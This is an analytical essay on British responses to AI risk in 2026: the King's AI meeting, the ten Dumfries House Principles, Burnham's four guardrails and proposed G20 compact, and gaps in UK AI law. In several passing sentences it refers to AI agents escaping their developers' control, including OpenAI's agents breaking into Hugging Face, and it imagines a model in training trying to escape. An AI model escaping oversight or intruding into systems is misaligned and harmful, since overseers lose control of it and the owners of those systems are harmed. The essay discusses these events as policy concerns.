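The two events differed even more in their formal power to make decisions. Bletchley was a meeting of governments, and 28 nations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on cooperating over the risks of frontier AI, according to Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* (2023). The King contributed a few minutes of video to Bletchley but hosted the Dumfries House meeting, where the guests mostly attended as individuals and signed nothing on the day.

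### The argument over a monarch as convener

The best argument for the King as a convener is that busy and powerful people accept his invitations, including executives who ignore most others, as The Next Web observed. Huang had agreed with Amodei on little that week, but he travelled to rural Ayrshire to meet people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The King also wants less from the AI leaders than a minister would. A British minister who meets Nvidia may want investment, or may be considering a rule that would affect its sales, and Nvidia's executives will prepare accordingly. The King cannot offer a subsidy or threaten a fine. He does not face an election, and he is likely to stay interested after the minister has moved to another department. Rivals can accept his invitation without appearing to give in to one another.

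The meeting was of some use to Britain because its technology deal with the United States was on hold. The Next Web suggested that the King's gathering might be the channel that still worked, and that it suited Hassabis, whose proposed global standards organisation had no obvious forum. An informal meeting lets people test such an idea before anyone has to vote on it, but attending at the King's invitation does not exempt them from American antitrust law.

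One objection is that the King lends the companies his prestige. Three in five Britons disliked the big AI companies, and such companies would welcome a photograph beside the King at an event about serving humanity. They got it on the first day, before they had agreed to anything, and its publicity value depended little on whether their representatives said something brave in the private session or said nothing.

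In the King's defence, the most prominent guests did not need his help. O'Sullivan puts Nvidia's value at $5 trillion, and Huang had already dined at Windsor. The King also told the guests publicly that their work was deeply concerning. Refusing to meet them would have spared the Crown any association with their companies, but the companies would have carried on as before.

That reply is fair as far as Huang is concerned, but the problem remains. The King's prestige attracts companies because they value it, so he cannot use it this way without giving them some of it. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on what they gave in return, which on 17 September was very little. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks, was a few years away. Friar called for joint work on safety.

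The other objection is that the monarch was straying into policy. The Next Web pointed out that whether a private gathering is convening or lobbying depends on what people say there, which outsiders cannot know. The King's published opening remarks recommended no particular law or policy, but they don't show what was said in the private part of the day. Narayan, a cabinet-level minister, was meeting companies he might one day have to regulate, and they had as much opportunity to lobby him as he had to question them.

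A convener can also influence a discussion by choosing the guests. Thirty people who mostly build or sell AI will probably produce different principles from thirty who mostly lose work to it. The presence of the Pope's adviser suggests that the organisers wanted more than a trade meeting, but outsiders cannot judge how balanced it was without a full guest list. The organisers could easily have published one. Ditchley's rule protects who said what, but its wording does not require them to hide who came.

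The strongest argument for the King's approach is that Ditchley continued the talks in private after the meeting, and by December they had produced the ten principles. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles as drawn up with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others. When the King brought technology leaders to Buckingham Palace for the launch, he said the issue had become "even more acute" since they met in Scotland, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

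## The ten Dumfries House Principles and what they commit anyone to

The Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026, eleven weeks after the meeting in Ayrshire. The document contains ten short statements about how people should build and use AI, with notes on what they mean in practice. It has no legal force and no signatures.

### How the text was written

Contributors developed the text in confidential talks after the September meeting. According to the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, they included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. Reporters had not named Microsoft or Amazon among the companies at the September meeting.

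The announcement names no Chinese company, though it refers to "other major technology companies" without listing them. In 2023, ahead of the Bletchley Park summit, Ditchley and the University of California, Berkeley, ran a similar discussion for Chinese participants and leading AI researchers.

The King thanked the contributors to the principles for persevering through "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He did not say what they had disagreed about, and outsiders do not know whether anyone proposed a limit on the pace of AI and lost the argument. Amodei published his principles for legislation in November, during the talks, so at least one company taking part wanted governments to do more than the finished text calls for.

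### The ten principles

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the ten headings in order.

1. "AI is an essential engine of human progress." This is a claim about the value of AI and asks nobody to do anything. Someone who thinks the world would be better off without advanced AI could not accept it, but every company in the talks could.
2. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense." The heading recommends care with the most capable models, whose abilities and faults even their makers do not fully know.
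3. "AI must serve human beings and the environment." The two can conflict. A data centre might train a useful medical model and use up a dry region's water, and the heading gives no way to decide whether that is acceptable.
4. "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable." Whoever controls powerful AI, whether a company or a government, should have to answer to somebody. The heading leaves open whether that means courts, voters or shareholders.
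5. "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate." A person must answer for the gravest decisions, presumably including those about life and death. An army officer could not blame a program for choosing the wrong target.
6. "The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital." This brings in robots, driverless cars and other machines that AI controls.
7. "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design." Developers should build these qualities in from the start and not rely on a filter they add at the end. An honest system would not invent a source or pretend to be a person.
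8. "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly." The burdens might include lost jobs and dearer electricity. Political parties have always disagreed about what a fair share is, and this heading does not choose between them.
9. AI can and should give people more chances of "fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity". This responds to the fear about jobs that was so strong in the 2026 polls, though it concerns the quality of work and makes no promise about the number of jobs.
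10. AI can and should also "expand the benefits of education" for young and disadvantaged people. A good AI tutor for a pupil whose parents cannot pay for a human one would be an example.

Two of the ten headings contain "must", five contain "should", and three are plain statements. None has a company, a developer or a government as its subject. "AI must serve human beings", for example, does not specify which people have to make that happen, and software cannot owe anyone a duty. A principle that began "Companies that train frontier models must" would have been much easier to apply, though harder to agree on.

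Journalists often made the wording firmer. The seventh heading expresses a hope that AI "should be" safe, honest and transparent. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News turned this into a requirement ("must be"), and LaCasse turned it into a promise by writing that developers "will build" such models. The Associated Press also reported the fifth heading as saying that humans must always be in control, but its actual wording calls for accountability, and only where the stakes are ultimate. The difference matters because the chief executive of a company whose agents escaped could be fully accountable, and could resign or go to prison, while nobody had any control over the agents. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about that situation, and holding someone responsible afterwards would not repair it.

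The two charities involved describe the document slightly differently. Ditchley calls its approach human-centred, while the King's Foundation calls it "human-centred and environmentally conscious". According to D'Cruz, the foundation also thinks the principles recognise the importance of drawing on the wisdom of the natural world. The foundation's description is closer to the King's own interests. Only one heading in the document mentions the environment, and it also mentions human beings.

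### The practical implications

The general wording would matter less if the notes beneath the headings were specific. According to Politico, as relayed by Thesis9, each principle has a set of "practical implications". Three of those the press picked out differ a good deal in how demanding they are.

The most definite principle is a right to appeal to a human being against the gravest decisions in which AI plays a part. Thesis9 gives health, education, justice and security as examples. An outsider could check whether an organisation honours this right by asking who hears the appeals and whether that person has the power to change the result. An appeal would be fairly easy to arrange for a pupil who disputes an exam grade, but harder in security, because a traveller whom an AI system has put on a watch list may never learn of the decision.

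Another implication is that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. A clear example would be a chatbot that keeps a lonely thirteen-year-old talking late at night by telling her it will be sad if she leaves. The method of protection is left open. It might be age checks, a ban on some kinds of product for children, or an on-screen warning, and these would cost companies very different amounts.

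The implication about data centres is weaker again. It is a warning that, with local opposition growing, a project may prove unsustainable, for environmental or political reasons, if its builders harm the environment or do not engage with the community. Engagement does not require consent, so a developer could hold a public meeting, listen to objections and then build the data centre anyway. The warning also appeals to the developer's self-interest, which may be the more persuasive approach with a company, but it gives residents no right to refuse a data centre.

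### Whether "prudence at the frontier" means slowing down

Only the second principle bears on the slowdown calls, since no other heading is about frontier models. It contains no request for slower development or for testing before release. "Prudence" means taking sensible care over foreseeable risks. A company could do that by testing a model for longer, delaying its release, training the next one more slowly or hiring more safety researchers. It could also think hard about the risks and carry on at the same speed.

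The accounts by Reuters, the Associated Press and Thesis9 mention no call in the document for a slower pace or compulsory tests. This is fairly good evidence that it does not plainly demand a slowdown. An agreement between the King and tech giants to slow AI would have been a much bigger story than the one these outlets ran, and their reporters would hardly have missed it.

The document does recognise the danger. The Associated Press quotes it as saying that developers must address the unintended consequences of AI, including "potential existential risks". The phrase is notable because people from the leading AI companies helped to write the document. Its inclusion also sets the document apart from Philip Ball, who in September had dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a fantasy. But "address" is as flexible as "prudence". Amodei would address existential risk by giving researchers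 more time before models become much stronger, while someone else might use today's models to speed up safety research.

One way to test a principle is to ask whether it would require anyone in the argument to behave differently. Huang opposed slowing down, but he said in September that a company should hold back a product that was not safe enough, so he could call himself prudent. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for some kinds of research is also prudent. A six-month wait would qualify too, and a two-day wait might. The principle does not distinguish between these cases, which is probably why everyone in the argument could accept it.

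A call for a slowdown would have needed at least a level of capability and a date or a rate, and a call for testing would have needed to set out who does the tests, what they look for and what happens when a model fails. Amodei came closer to this in November, when he wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He identifies a decision, who makes it and when they must make it. He also allows that developers may be unwilling and that somebody else may need to insist.

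The first two principles are also in tension. If AI is an essential engine of progress, every month of delay does harm, perhaps because patients die before a new drug arrives. A company under pressure to release a model could quote the first heading, and its safety staff could quote the second. The headings do not rank one above the other. Ditchley might reply that the principles are there to help people "ask the right questions". The question would at least have come up in that company, but the same people would decide it with or without the principles.

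### The reception at Buckingham Palace

The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace on the day of publication for those who had worked on the text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham and Hassabis attended. The King spoke about what he thought the guests had achieved, and his speech was warmer than the one in September.

He said the principles reflected an understanding that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces" and could develop in harmony, The Straits Times reported. He wanted society to benefit from AI's extraordinary power while ensuring "that humanity, as part of nature, remains sacred". He also praised the contributors' "remarkable willingness to listen", though he admitted this might not sound revolutionary.

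In September the King had told the guests that people were looking to them for reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny. In December he said, "The decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours", and added that the future would remain ours to shape. Few people would disagree that this ought to happen. If he meant it as a forecast, though, he was assuming that humanity will keep control, which he had treated as an open question eleven weeks earlier, and nothing in the principles makes that outcome more certain. He may have meant it as a reminder of responsibility, since he had just said that the principles placed "obligations on all of us".

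According to Thesis9, the King accepted that AI was changing too quickly for any set of principles to settle the matter, and warned that there was "little time to lose". James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story".

Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to what he called deeper human questions, about the values people want to live by and their relationship with technology. He has an obvious reason to prefer such questions, since new rules would constrain his company, but the suspicion is a little unfair because he had proposed a global standards organisation for AI in July. Still, people need regulation even when they agree on values, just as kitchens need inspectors even though people have long agreed that food should be safe to eat.

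He was more specific about what companies should build. LaCasse quotes him as saying that AI should be "the ultimate tool for science and human progress", and not an unaccountable, fully autonomous or conscious entity to which people might cede control. This goes further than the ten headings because it describes a kind of system that developers should not make. It also goes further than Ditchley, which said the principles could not resolve what AI's ultimate form would be. How much it rules out depends on the word "fully". Google DeepMind and its rivals all sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and none of them would call those agents fully autonomous.

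OpenAI sent George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer who now runs the company's work with national governments. His statement in Ditchley's announcement began with scientific and medical breakthroughs, economic growth and national security. He then said it was up to the people building AI to make sure "that safety sets the pace of progress" and to keep humans in control at all times.

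Osborne's sentence is closer to the slowdown calls than the principle he was welcoming is. If safety sets the pace, progress has to wait whenever safety research falls behind, which is more or less what Amodei had argued in September and Altman had accepted. Osborne did not say how OpenAI would know that safety had fallen behind, or who inside the company could stop a training run on those grounds. Even so, his sentence is a better basis for holding OpenAI to a promise than the document is.

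Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles in the most practical terms. He thought it was up to engineers to turn them into responsible practice, and he listed what that would require. Someone would have to be clearly accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design through use to decommissioning. Engineers would have to test and verify the system, keep monitoring it as it changed, and be equipped to intervene when something went wrong. An inspector could check for each of these things. The Academy also published a guide to the sustainable adoption of AI that week, which is voluntary, as the principles are.

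### What the companies agreed to

The headlines on 4 and 5 December made the principles sound like a deal. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, used the word "agreed" and called the principles rules. LaCasse wrote of "signatories" and of companies that had chosen to "sign on". According to LaCasse's headline, the UK had secured the pledges, although a charity, not the government, ran the talks.

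Ditchley was more careful in its own announcement. It said that the people at the reception had "contributed to the development of the Principles" and that they included participants from the companies, but it did not say that the companies had adopted the text. A participant from Nvidia does not commit the company to the Principles by contributing to them. This is especially clear if the talks followed Ditchley's usual rule that people take part in a personal capacity.

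The details support Ditchley's version. Faisal's own article says the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Thesis9 found that they carry no penalties and that no body checks whether companies follow them, though the same article later refers to "the signatories". The foundation said the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

The principles are fairly clearly not binding, although LaCasse thought this was unclear on the day. A charity cannot make law, and neither can the King by hosting a reception. A contract needs parties who mean to take on legal obligations to one another, but the principles name no parties and there is no sign of any such intention. No regulator has adopted them as a code it can apply to the firms it supervises.

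It is doubtful that the principles amount to even a voluntary commitment. In September, Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators, a specific action that outsiders could later check. The closest thing to a commitment in Ditchley's announcement is "we welcome", from Osborne, the only company executive quoted, and welcoming a principle doesn't mean promising to do anything.

The American commitments, unlike the British ones, have deadlines. The White House and the main AI developers settled a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September, and President Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines for it in early December. LaCasse reports that companies were to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Nobody knew what would happen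 to a company that missed a deadline, so these commitments might have no more force than the British ones. But on 1 January a journalist could ring each company and ask for the name of its evaluator, whereas asking whether it had been prudent would not get a useful answer.

The Times called the document the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that King John accepted in 1215. The barons saw that a promise from someone powerful needs a means of enforcement, so one clause let a committee of 25 of them seize the king's castles and lands if he broke his word and did not put it right within 40 days. This did not work well, since the pope annulled the charter within about ten weeks and a civil war followed.

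Thesis9 sees some value in a text without enforcement, because campaigners, journalists and politicians can quote it. If a company whose staff helped to write the principles later sells a system that leaves people no way to appeal to a human, critics can quote the principle against it. This works best where the text is specific, as it is on appeals. The second principle would be much harder to use this way, because almost any company can point to something prudent it did.

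### A patient who objects to an AI ranking

Suppose an NHS hospital in England has 40 patients waiting for an operation and uses an AI system to rank them by urgency. A woman in a lot of pain learns that she is 31st. She thinks the system ranked her too low because her records are incomplete, and she objects.

The principles support her. Health is one of the areas in which people should be able to appeal to a human being, and the order in which patients get an operation is surely a consequential decision. The fifth principle implies that a person at the hospital, not the software, should answer for the ranking if her life depends on it. The seventh implies that the hospital should be able to tell her that it used AI and roughly what counted against her. A good appeal would give her a doctor with the time to read her notes and the authority to move her up the list. Talking to a doctor who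 can only confirm that the computer produced the number 31 would not really be an appeal.

If she moves from 31st to 12th, 19 other patients each wait a little longer, and none of them took part in her appeal. People who are confident, well educated or fluent in English are more likely to complain, so a hospital that honours the right of appeal without much thought may share the burdens less fairly, which would go against the eighth principle. The hospital could reduce the problem by having a doctor check a random sample of rankings as well as the disputed ones. The headings do not require this, though it fits them.

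If the hospital refuses to hear her, she cannot enforce the principles. Neither the hospital nor the firm that sold it the software agreed to follow them. Ditchley has no complaints office, and a judge would not order a hospital to follow principles published by a charity.

She does have some rights, but they come from ordinary law that predates the King's meeting. British data protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025, covers significant decisions that organisations make about people without meaningful human involvement. The organisation has to tell her about the decision and let her put her case, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The law restricts such decisions further when they rely on sensitive information such as medical records. A regulator can investigate and fine organisations that break these rules. If the ranking put disabled patients or an ethnic minority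 at an unjustified disadvantage, she might also have a claim under the Equality Act. Because an NHS hospital is a public body, she could also ask a court to review whether it had acted lawfully, though that is slow and expensive for someone who needs an operation.

The data protection rights apply only when a decision involves no meaningful human involvement, so they don't cover a case where a doctor really considered the AI's ranking before approving it. Under the principles, according to Thesis9's summary, patients should be able to appeal whenever AI "is involved" in a decision this important, which would cover that case. Hospitals are likely to use AI this way, with staff approving what the system suggests, so the wider wording could help many patients if it ever became a duty.

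The hospital could make it one without waiting for Parliament. English courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise about how it will treat people. If the hospital published a policy saying that any patient may ask a doctor to reconsider an AI ranking, and then turned this patient away, she would have a much better case. It could also write the same requirement into its contract with the software supplier, so that the system had to record its reasons in a form a doctor could check.

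## The British government's case for human control by international agreement

Ministers, unlike the King, could have responded to the calls for a slowdown by legislating. They instead sought an international agreement that people must stay in control of AI. By early December they had published neither a draft agreement nor a bill on frontier AI.

### The first answers in September

Louise Haigh, the First Secretary and in effect the deputy prime minister, spoke on Tuesday 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press quoted her as saying that the government had a "solemn duty" to reduce the risks of AI and must "heed the warnings" of the people developing it. She said there were huge risks to national security and society without "the right guardrails", and that Britain was ready to work with other countries.

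Haigh accepted Amodei's warning but did not join his call to slow AI development. She spoke of guardrails, which can apply at any pace of development.

By then the government had turned down a more drastic proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence that Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back the bill. The government said it was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

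A week later, Burnham set out an alternative. He promised to use Britain's upcoming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. According to Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, Burnham also thought governments, not tech companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. At the Labour Party conference in Liverpool at the end of the month, he called the planned agreement a "new global code".

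Narayan, who had been at Dumfries House on the 17th, was less receptive to the warnings. He wanted countries to "harden and build defenses", according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Fortune, 2026). On 1 October he said there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and that the government had to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

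Britain can build defences without anyone else's permission, which is a big advantage over a slowdown. Defences are also the right response to criminals who use AI to break into computers. They are a weaker response to what Amodei feared, because if AI keeps improving at the present rate, the defenders must keep improving just as fast without knowing what they will be defending against.

None of the three ministers asked AI companies to slow down in these statements. Narayan (2026) came closest, in a letter of 23 September telling Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and technology committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range could include a slowdown, but the letter does not commit anyone to one.

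### Burnham's evidence on 30 November

By the end of November the prime minister sounded much more worried than his AI minister had in October. On 30 November Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of MPs who chair other Commons committees. Three days earlier, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. According to the official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), he told the MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools. Officials had taken services offline under a rehearsed plan. Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that anyone had taken personal data, but people could not make new claims online.

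Byrne asked how Burnham would protect the country from such attacks, and from AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. Burnham said he wanted that day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". He read from a letter the UK AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, which warned that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. He added that AI capable of improving itself without people seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months", and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

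His best-known phrase that day has two versions. In the written statement Downing Street released, he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" because AI may soon be able to build its successors without human control. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, quotes him as telling the MPs that "we're at the tipping point", beyond which AI could do serious harm. The spoken version puts the tipping point in the present but is vaguer about what happens next. The written version is more useful because it describes a development people can watch for.

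Burnham's evidence also supports his worry about misuse better than his worry about people losing control of AI. In the attack on the department, people used an AI tool that apparently did what they wanted. The same is true of most of the attacks in the November figures, as far as anyone has said. Those attacks show that AI is already making crime easier, but for the risk of losing control, Burnham was relying on the institute's letter and on what the AI companies had told him.

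Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Byrne presses him on whether the companies would go along with his plans, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed" and that "even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating". These conversations may be why he sounded so different from Narayan in October. They also put him in a slightly awkward position, because the people who warned him run the companies responsible for the acceleration.

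### The four guardrails

Burnham proposed four principles, which Downing Street called guardrails, as the start of an agreement. The first is control, which means that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is transparency, which would require developers to tell governments and the public about the risks they know of and to report incidents quickly. The third would have independent experts check whether developers were managing those risks, perhaps from inside the companies, as Amodei had suggested in September. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good and that developers should keep powerful models away from "bad actors".

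Burnham mentioned the King's work in the same answer, and the two lists overlap. Burnham's is shorter and in places much firmer. His transparency guardrail gives developers a task, which none of the ten Dumfries House headings does. An inspector could check whether a company had reported an incident and how long it took to report it.

None of the guardrails limits the pace of development, but the first might do so indirectly if anyone took it literally. In its letter, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Self 2026, *Burnham*). A government that insisted on being able to notice and correct a failing system would then have to stop its companies from building such systems until the evidence existed, which would take far longer than Anthropic's 14 days. Burnham did not draw this conclusion, and a company could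 easily sign up to the guardrail by promising to do its best.

### The plan for Manchester, and what comes sooner

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December 2026. Burnham wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency, and the Associated Press reports that he hopes world leaders will ratify it when they meet in Manchester in November 2027.

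"Ratify" is probably too strong a word. Countries ratify treaties through their own constitutional processes, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. G20 leaders normally end a summit by endorsing a statement that is not legally binding. The compact could still lead to a treaty or to matching national laws, but a leader's approval in Manchester would not by itself create a binding rule.

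*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, set out several steps that Burnham's government planned to take before then. The AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, so that other countries could discuss them there. Britain would also offer the institute's expertise to other governments, and to companies that wanted an independent evaluation of their models. Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he planned to speak to Altman within days.

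At home, most of the early measures were about cyberattacks. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the attack on the department and a quick review of every other department's defences. The government promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Barker reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". This is sensible advice in case a bank goes offline for a week, but it doesn't protect people against the dangers in the institute's letter.

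The standards are the most important of the early steps. Negotiators in Miami will have specific proposals to debate if the standards specify what a developer must test for and what result should stop a release. If the standards only repeat the guardrails at greater length, Britain will have used up part of the year before anyone starts on the hard questions.

### Why one country's law cannot set the pace

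The case for going through the G20 begins with competition among several companies, in more than one country, to build the same thing. Safety depends on when the first of them builds a dangerous system, so holding back only one gains very little time. If the leader is six months from such a system and its nearest rival is eight months away, a law that makes the leader wait a year delays the danger by two months. To gain the whole year, governments would have to hold back every company that could otherwise build one in the next 18 months.

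Britain is badly placed to keep AI under human control on its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company could train its models elsewhere, and a British law on training would not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI in California. The British public would still be exposed to the danger, since a swarm of agents that took over the internet would affect Britain wherever it started.

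An agreement would also address Strand's point that nobody will slow down unless they believe their rivals will too. If all the companies had to accept the same limits and could see the others keeping to them, a company could stop without losing to its rivals.

Burnham's choice of human control as the core principle helps the case for an international agreement. The American and Chinese governments disagree about a great deal, but neither wants an AI system that nobody can switch off, whoever built it. Their interests overlap less on misuse, because a government may want powerful hacking tools for its own spies. Britain might also be easier to trust as a broker because it is not competing for first place in AI. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, quoted by the Associated Press, said Britain was not leading the world in AI the way the United States and China were,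 "but we are a voice".

This is a good argument about pace but a much weaker one against any British law in the meantime. A duty to report incidents, for example, does not depend on what China does. The European Union did not wait for the G20 before requiring companies that offer the most powerful models there to assess the risks and report serious incidents. Britain could make two of Burnham's own guardrails, transparency and independent checks, law for any company that sells its models in the country.

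### What stands in the way of a compact

Nobody outside the government can judge the compact yet, because there is no text. The guardrails are brief and don't specify which models they cover, who the independent experts would be, or what would happen to a country that broke its commitments. Burnham could fairly reply that a text written in London would look like a British plan for everyone else to sign. He told the MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here". But other governments will eventually need to see a draft, and negotiators usually discover their disagreements only when they have one.

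The timetable is harder to defend. In September 2026 Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be possible within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, but the leaders are not due in Manchester until November. His forecast could easily be wrong, but Burnham has good reason to take it seriously, since he had just told Parliament that people in the AI companies were worried about the acceleration. The institute also warned him that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, so if he waits for proof before speeding up the talks, he could be too late.

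Britain has moved faster than this before. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023, and the governments there signed their declaration that November, although it was easier to agree because it required little of anyone. International agreements take time, and a bad one signed in a hurry might be worse than a good one signed a year later, but Burnham could still call the leaders together in the spring for a first, narrower deal, such as one on reporting incidents. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker thought his timeline "could shift dramatically".

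American resistance could defeat the plan. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a statement, and the United States had been asking the group not to create mechanisms for governing AI. Burnham seems to have chosen his language with this in mind. He told the committee that AI lacked guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", and described his four principles as the start of a conversation about global ones.

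This may persuade the American government to negotiate, but Burnham could lose the most important part of the compact. An agreement with no new body, no inspections and no limits would be much easier for Washington to accept, but it would leave each country to report on itself. The third guardrail would let independent experts into American and Chinese laboratories. The United States has opposed this kind of mechanism, so Burnham will have achieved something if the final agreement actually gives them that access.

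The last difficulty is that the government also wants the industry's money. Alencar (2026) reports in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* that Burnham signed a technology deal with the United States on 21 September, as the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey was preparing to call for a pause in AI. The new cabinet committee will have to promote AI as well as manage its dangers. A single US agency once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation.

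A government can honestly want both. Burnham told the MPs that AI could bring huge gains in health research and productivity, and ignoring those would be a different kind of failure. Britain might also learn more from companies that invest there than from companies it has driven away. But a government that hopes for a new data centre will find it harder to tell the company building it to wait, and the guardrails have not yet required Burnham to choose between the investment and the delay.

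### Where a British AI bill stands

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

MPs had been asking about legislation since before the slowdown calls. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked Narayan about the July break-in at Hugging Face. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements".

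At the Labour conference, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Neither reason amounts to a ban. A shortage of data centres is a practical obstacle that the government is trying to remove. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position" on copyright. Training a model on other people's work without permission may infringe their rights, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners would have to sue. A developer can avoid the problem by paying for licences or using its own material.

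It can also train the model abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging among other things that the company had copied its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of the claim because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Copyright law is also a poor safety rule because it treats harmless and dangerous models alike, and would allow a superintelligent system trained entirely on licensed books.

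Sobel's bill would close this gap by banning the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law, and the Commons scheduled its second reading for 13 November. Such bills almost never become law without the government's help, because ministers control most of the time for debate. Sobel was among the MPs present when Burnham gave evidence on 30 November.

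Ministers do support the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still going through Parliament at the end of November. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers said they would add a commitment to review whether government services should be covered too.

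This rule would be binding, but mostly on the victims of an attack. If an AI company's agents broke into a British hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the hospital would have to report the attack within a day. The government's summary of the bill includes no requirement for the AI company to report that its agents had escaped, or to test its next model more carefully.

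Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is examining this question. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which MPs then put to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee planned to judge the bill's protections against what it heard, including how companies test their models and report incidents. Byrne told Burnham in November that the four guardrails echoed many principles in a report the committee had just published.

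### What ministers can do to a developer now

Ministers have several powers that affect AI companies, but Parliament designed none of them to control how capable a model becomes. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or undo the purchase of a British AI company if the deal threatens national security, but the Act doesn't let them decide what the company builds. Independent regulators can fine companies that misuse personal data or break competition law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act against illegal content on many online services.

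The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model for testing or to stop its release. Downing Street reflected this in its wording on 30 November, saying that Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help.

If the institute found that a model in training at a London company was trying to escape, it could warn the company, and Burnham could telephone the chief executive. Most executives would probably listen, but if this one refused, ministers might have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and they would lapse after 30 days. The regulations might let ministers shut down a data centre in Britain, but the company could have a copy of the model running in another country.

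## Demands for binding limits, and objections to any slowdown

Two groups in Britain were dissatisfied with Burnham's guardrails and the King's principles. One thought only binding rules would restrain the AI companies, and the other thought slowing AI down would be a mistake however it was done. The groups were partly addressing different questions, since several of those who wanted new laws did not ask for slower progress, and much of the British opposition was to regulation in general and dates from before September.

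### Stuart Russell's reply to the principles

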